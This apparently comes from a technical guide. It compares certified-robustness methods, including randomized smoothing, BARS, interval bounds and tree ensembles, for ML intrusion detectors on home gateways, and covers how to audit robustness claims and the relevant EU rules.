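F(x + δ) = F(x) for every δ with 0 ≤ δ_i ≤ b_i

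The permitted flows form a box with unequal sides, and x is at one corner. The smallest ℓ2 ball around x that contains this box has a radius of √(0.10² + 0.05² + 0.30²) = 0.32. This ball also contains flows with 64 extra packets, or with 320 kB more received data. A good detector may classify such flows differently from x, and the ℓ2 certificate then fails because of changes this attacker can't make.

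The zero in the last row is also an assumption. If dummy packets make the server send back more data, the developer has to raise that limit.

Zakariyya and colleagues scale each feature by its smallest and largest values in the data set. If the longest recorded flow lasts a minute, a limit of 0.05 means 3 seconds, but if it lasts an hour, the same limit means 3 minutes. A developer should therefore state the limits in bytes, packets and seconds.

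Offline, the developer should certify the malicious test flows, because an attacker wants to disguise those. On live traffic, the gateway should certify its "benign" decisions. If a live flow x′ has already been altered, the original lies in the box of flows x′ − δ. The gateway should certify that whole box, so that the certificate covers the original too, as the opening section explained.

### Giving each feature its own noise

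Randomized smoothing can fit this box better if each feature gets a different amount of noise. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *BARS*, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation w_i to feature i. The decision then stays the same for every change δ with

√(Σ(δ_i/w_i)²) < Φ⁻¹(p_A)

This follows from the theorem of Cohen and colleagues, because dividing every feature by its w_i turns the noise into ordinary Gaussian noise with σ = 1.

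If the developer sets each w_i to the attacker's limit and adds no noise to the received bytes, the largest attack makes the left side √3 ≈ 1.73. The leading class then needs more than 95.8% of the votes, and at an error rate of 0.001, 163 unanimous votes are enough. Equal noise on all features would need σ = 0.185 to cover the same attack with the same share of votes. This noise would typically change the packet count by 37 instead of 10 and would also disturb the received bytes.

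Because the attacker can only add to a flow's features, the actual flow lies at a corner of the box. The gateway can take the votes at the centre instead, so that no flow in the box is more than half a limit away in any feature. This lowers the left side to 0.87, the required share to 80.7%, and the number of unanimous votes needed to 33. The certificate still covers the whole box, including the actual flow.

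Wang and colleagues instead train the noise widths to place noisy copies near the decision boundary, then adjust the overall scale to maximize the average radius. The radius for feature i is w_i·Φ⁻¹(p_A), and they average it over all features. This average can hide a weak feature. Radii of 0.02, 0.03 and 1.00 have a mean of 0.35, yet a change of 0.03 in the first feature alone may flip the decision. Each radius also holds only if the attacker leaves every other feature unchanged.

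The tests covered three detectors. Kitsune learns to reproduce normal traffic and flags whatever it reproduces badly, CADE flags traffic unlike any class in its training data, and ACID sorts traffic into known classes. The table gives the mean radius, counting misclassified flows as zero, for ordinary smoothing and for two versions of BARS. BARS-L uses the Gaussian noise described above, and BARS-G uses other distributions. The times are averages per flow for BARS-L on a server with an RTX 3090 graphics processor.

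| Detector and traffic | Ordinary smoothing | BARS-L | BARS-G | Time per flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitsune, benign (Mirai data) | 0.195 | 0.341 | 0.421 | 14 ms |
| Kitsune, benign (SSDP flood data) | 0.782 | 1.031 | 1.306 | 14 ms |
| CADE, benign | 0.009 | 0.018 | 0.023 | 0.6 ms |
| CADE, password guessing | 0.004 | 0.017 | 0.018 | 0.5 ms |
| ACID, benign | 0.312 | 0.395 | 0.484 | 3 ms |
| ACID, botnet | 0.342 | 0.407 | 0.511 | 3 ms |

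Every certificate uses about 10,000 noisy copies, which the graphics processor classifies in parallel.

Wang and colleagues report that BARS takes 99% less time on average than complete verification, but that comparison includes 100 runs of each verifier, one for each limit on a curve. A gateway with a fixed limit needs only one run. On the first Kitsune data set, one run of interval bounds combined with CROWN would take about 2 ms per flow (the total time divided by 100), a seventh of the time for BARS-L. One run of the complete verifier β-CROWN would take about 0.1 seconds. Neither verifier could handle ACID, whose activation functions use sines.

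### Why BARS-G does not certify a fixed detector

BARS-G reports the largest radii, but its theorem doesn't cover a detector that uses the same noise for every flow. The theorem compares the votes at x with votes at x + δ under a different noise distribution that depends on δ. The gateway has no access to δ, so it can't sample from that distribution.

A detector with one feature shows the consequence. It calls everything malicious except flows with a value between 0.6 and 0.8. The noise comes from a long-tailed distribution that BARS-G often uses (ISRU), scaled by 0.1, so the share of noise values below v is

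½ + v/(2·√(0.01 + v²))

At x = 0.2, only 0.8% of noisy copies fall in the benign range, and the other 99.2% vote "malicious". BARS-G computes a radius of 0.55 from these votes. But if the attacker raises the feature by only 0.5, to 0.7, then 71% of the copies vote "benign", so the decision changes inside the supposedly certified region.

BARS-L avoids this problem if the device uses the same noise widths for all flows. For CADE and ACID, Wang and colleagues fit separate noise to each class of traffic. But a live flow has no label, and if the detector's first prediction selected the noise, an attacker could change the noise by changing the prediction. A developer should therefore use BARS-L with one fixed set of widths, preferably based on the attacker's limits.

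### Flags, derived features and inserted packets

Some features have no sensible distance between their values. A TCP flag, a one-bit marker in a packet header, is either 0 or 1. Port numbers have an order, but two ports with nearby numbers may serve unrelated purposes.

*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (Li, 2026) divides features into those an attacker can set directly, those that change indirectly, and those that the remote host or network determines. It adds noise only to the first group. That group has 14 features in CIC-IDS-2018, a public dataset of traffic from a test network, and 27 in RT-IoT2022, a dataset of IoT traffic. Restricting the noise this way reduced the abstention rate on CIC-IDS-2018 from 68% to 8%.

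Most of that gain came from training the detector on the same kind of noise. The advantage was 4 to 19 percentage points over ordinary smoothing whose detector had also been trained on its own noise. Adding noise to as many features as the attacker controls, but chosen at random, gave results within 2 points on average. The choice of features still matters because it determines which attacks the proof covers.

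At a limit of 0.05 per controlled feature, Li certifies 55% to 100% of flows on CIC-IDS-2018 and a second data set. On the IoT data, certified accuracy was at most 24% with the standard training, and more noisy training copies raised it to 76% for one model and 69% for another. Both are language models with 8 billion parameters, and each certificate takes 220 runs, so this detector would need a server. The smoothing method works with any classifier, though.

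The threat model has gaps that are more serious than the running time. Li lists TCP flags among the features an attacker controls, but changing a flag from 0 to 1 is a change of 1 in ℓ2. The median certified radii are between about 0.45 and 0.96, so a typical certificate doesn't cover a single changed flag. Li argues that an attacker limited to a change of 0.15 can't change a flag. This is true within the mathematical model, but a real attacker who writes the packets can change flags anyway.

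The other gap is that an attacker can change some features indirectly. On CIC-IDS-2018, Li doesn't count the average delay between packets as a feature the attacker can change, because the server's timing affects it too. But an attacker who delays outgoing packets also changes this average, and the certificate holds only if it stays fixed. The developer should either set a limit and add noise for such features or remove them from the detector.

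A gateway can cover changes to a few binary flags by testing every combination. Five flags have 32 combinations, and the certificate holds if all of them get the same class. In the four-feature example, with the votes taken at the corner, each combination would need 244 unanimous votes to keep the total error rate at 0.001, or 7,808 in total. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead derives one certificate for joint changes to discrete and continuous inputs.

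Detectors that read the sequence of packets need another approach, because inserting one packet shifts the position of every later one. *CertTA* (Yan, Liu and colleagues) smooths over padding, delays and dummy packets together. It tests three attacks on six traffic models and reports much stronger guarantees than earlier methods. *MARS* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) also adapts smoothing to intrusion detectors, and considers natural corruption of the data as well as deliberate evasion.

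### Comparing the methods

The next table compares the methods from the earlier sections. A deterministic guarantee has no sampling error, although rounding or a software bug can still make it false.

| Method | Guarantee | Permitted change | Where the computation runs | Work per live input | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CROWN, branch and bound | Deterministic | ℓ∞ or a box | Workstation | None | Proofs cover test inputs or a few fixed ranges |
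| Integer verifiers such as QVIP | Deterministic | ℓ∞ or a box | Workstation | None | Only very small networks |
| Interval bounds with certified training | Deterministic | ℓ∞ or a box | Device | About two passes | Low accuracy on difficult tasks |
| Lipschitz bound | Deterministic | ℓ2 | Workstation, then device | One pass and a few comparisons | Small radii, and special training |
| Tree ensembles | Deterministic | ℓ∞ or a box | Device | Roughly ten predictions | May certify few inputs without special training |
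| Randomized smoothing | Stated confidence | ℓ2, or one width per feature | Device or server | Tens to 100,000 passes | Abstentions and running time |
| Running every possible input | Exact | Any | Device or workstation | One lookup | Only about three 8-bit inputs |

RRISE, Laplace-Bridged Smoothing and BARS-G are missing because their radii are not certificates for the deployed classifier. Private and federated training are also missing because neither proves anything about altered inputs.

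### Choosing for three devices

On a microcontroller, boosted trees are the best starting point for the traffic detector. The check described earlier adds up the worst leaf value the attacker can reach in each tree, and it works directly with the box. At each split, it follows both branches if the attacker can push the feature across the threshold, and only one if the feature is fixed. It also follows both branches when the split is on a flag the attacker controls.

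Suppose a positive total means "malicious" and the detector has three trees:

- The first splits on duration at 0.5. The flow has 0.4 and the attacker can raise it to 0.7, so the tree returns +0.6 or −0.2.
- The second splits on received bytes, which the attacker can't change, and returns +0.5.
- The third splits on outgoing packets at 0.12. The flow has 0.10 and the attacker can raise it to 0.15, so the tree returns +0.4 or +0.1.

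The lowest possible total is −0.2 + 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.4, so the detector still classifies the flow as malicious. The developer needs to retrain with the large-spread condition only if this check certifies too few of the malicious test flows.

A gateway like the Raspberry Pi can use the same trees. If a neural network detects attacks much better, the next option is interval bounds with certified training, which give a deterministic guarantee over the box. Smoothing is also practical here. A network with 115 inputs and two hidden layers of 32 units needs about 4,800 multiplications per pass, so at a billion multiplications per second, 163 passes take about a millisecond. But with 115 features, the attacker may control far more than three. If 25 features can all reach their limits, the left side of the condition rises from 1.73 to 5, and certification would take about 24 million samples even if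 every vote agreed. Wider noise reduces that number if the detector stays accurate under it.

The gateway also has to limit how many flows it certifies, because someone could otherwise use up its processor time by opening thousands of connections per second. It might certify only flows to important devices and apply a fixed rule to the rest.

A gateway with server access can use a larger model and thousands of votes. At the 14 ms that Wang and colleagues measured for Kitsune, one graphics processor could certify about 70 flows per second. But the household then has to trust more than the mathematics:

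- The server must use the stated model, arithmetic, noise and limits, and the gateway must act on the server's decision, not on a single pass of its own.
- The answer must belong to the current flow. A digital signature should cover the features, the model version, the limits and a fresh random number, or an attacker could replay an old certificate.
- The server's operator sees a record of the household's traffic.
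- The gateway needs a safe rule for when the connection fails, since an attacker may block it deliberately.

A signature proves who sent the certificate but doesn't prove that the computation was correct. If the model also fits on the gateway, the gateway can check a sample of the votes. The gateway chooses the random seed for the noise after the flow has ended, and the server returns one bit for each of 10,000 votes, or 1.25 kB. The gateway then recomputes 100 random votes. If the server had falsified 5% of the votes, this check would catch it 99.4% of the time. Both sides need to use integer arithmetic so that an honest server's results match the gateway's exactly. If the model is too large for the gateway, the household has to trust the server.

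### Checking someone else's certificate

The word "robust" in a title or a data sheet doesn't imply a certificate. Zakariyya and colleagues use it for a detector that they tested with four kinds of altered input. Jin and Apostolaki (2025), in *Robustifying ML-powered Network Classifiers with PANTS*, report that their method makes network classifiers 52.7% more robust, which is also a measured result and not a proof. A report that does claim certificates can still have several faults:

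| What to check | How a fault appears in the report |
|---|---|
| Model and arithmetic | Certificates for a float32 network, but an 8-bit network in the product |
| Norm, limit and scaling | A "radius of 0.35" with no norm or physical units, or an average over features |
| Abstentions | A certified accuracy that leaves out inputs without a decision |
| Classifier that runs | Certificates from 10,000 votes beside the running time of a single pass |
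| Approximations | A large speed-up without a proof that the new value is still a lower bound |
| Classes | One overall figure for a test set that is mostly benign |

To check the model, the buyer can ask for cryptographic hashes, which are short fingerprints of files, of the certified and shipped models. Different hashes mean that someone changed the file after certification, perhaps by pruning or quantizing it. If the hashes match, the buyer still needs to check the arithmetic.

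How abstentions are counted can greatly change a detector's reported accuracy. Suppose a smoothed detector abstains on 6,800 of 10,000 flows, certifies the correct label for 3,100, and certifies the wrong label for 100. Its certified accuracy is 31%, but counting only the flows with a decision would give 97%. Even a low abstention rate can cause many interruptions. At 8%, a household with 10,000 flows a day would have 800 without a decision.

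The mix of classes can be just as misleading. One of the data sets that Zakariyya and colleagues use is 93.3% benign. A detector that calls every flow benign would have a certified accuracy of 93.3% on it at any limit, but would never detect an attack. The report should therefore give certified accuracy for malicious flows separately.

Approximations are harder to judge because some are harmless. For BARS-G, Wang and colleagues replaced the bell curve's cumulative function Φ with a simpler formula when they generated the noise. On Kitsune's Mirai data, the time fell from 186 to 20 seconds and the mean radius rose from 0.164 to 0.421. A radius that grows after an approximation is suspicious, but changing the noise formula doesn't by itself make the radius false, because the noise changes too. Using the same replacement in Φ⁻¹(p_A), which turns votes into a radius, would require a bound on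 its error.

The buyer can also test an approximation without studying the proof, by attacking the deployed classifier within the certified limit and by comparing the fast method with real votes on a few hundred inputs. These are the tests that raised doubts about Laplace-Bridged Smoothing or could settle them.

### Does certified robustness make a model secure?

Cullen and colleagues, whose objections about certified adversarial examples and mismatched norms appear in the opening section, argue that even a correct certificate may do little for security. They say a deployed certification method provides reliable information only when it does not issue a certificate, which shows that the input may be close to another class.

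Wang and colleagues also used the radius to detect attacks. They altered botnet flows until ACID called them benign, then flagged every "benign" flow with a small radius as a possible attack. With BARS-L, 98% of the flagged flows were attacks, and 92% of all attacks were flagged. But the botnet flows weren't altered to avoid this test. An attacker who knew about it could search for changes that gave a large radius while ACID still called the flow benign. The certificates themselves gave no protection against the attack, because it could change each feature by up to 0.4. Cullen and colleagues call the link between small radii and attacks a heuristic without theoretical backing.

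Cullen and colleagues also criticise how researchers present results. A radius of 2 means little without the distances between typical inputs, because all other clean inputs might lie within it, or none. Papers rarely compare memory, running time and parallelism across families of methods. VNN-COMP provides a shared test for verifiers but doesn't cover smoothing or Lipschitz certificates. Cullen and colleagues consider most certification code to be at an early stage, and recommend a shared, audited library like OpenDP, which is used for differential privacy.

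They raise and answer two objections. They accept the first, that a partial improvement is still an improvement, but expect the word "guarantee" to make users neglect other defences. They answer the second, that researchers write for specialists and can leave communication for later, by arguing that managers and customers already rely on AI systems and may overestimate what a certificate covers.

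The reply to this, given in the opening section, is that a certificate on a live input rules out a changed decision if the attacker stays within the limit. That reply depends on a realistic limit, which is easier to state for padding and delay than for the appearance of a photograph. The complaint about code is also weaker now that Tobler and colleagues have published a certifier with a machine-checked proof, although Murray's false certificates show that such a proof can still leave out the arithmetic.

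The main danger that Cullen and colleagues describe comes from vague claims, so a developer can avoid it by being precise. "Certified secure against adversarial attacks" is far too broad. A better claim would be "For 83% of malicious test flows, adding up to 10 kB, 10 packets and 18 seconds can't change the correct decision." The buyer can test that claim and see that it doesn't cover stolen passwords, new types of attack or a changed TCP flag.

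### Standards and law

Neither the EU AI Act nor the EU Cyber Resilience Act requires a formal proof of robustness. Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, with measures against threats including adversarial examples where appropriate. The National Law Review's July 2026 article *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* gives 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 as the new starting dates for the high-risk duties, which probably don't apply to a home intrusion detector. The Cyber Resilience Act applies to connected products such as gateways and requires manufacturers to assess security risks, design products accordingly and fix vulnerabilities. A certificate could support the risk assessment but can't replace it. Manufacturers' duty to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents began on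 11 September 2026, and most other duties begin on 11 December 2027. ISO/IEC 24029-2, a voluntary standard from 2023, describes how to use formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks, so a developer who claims to follow it should have proofs to show.
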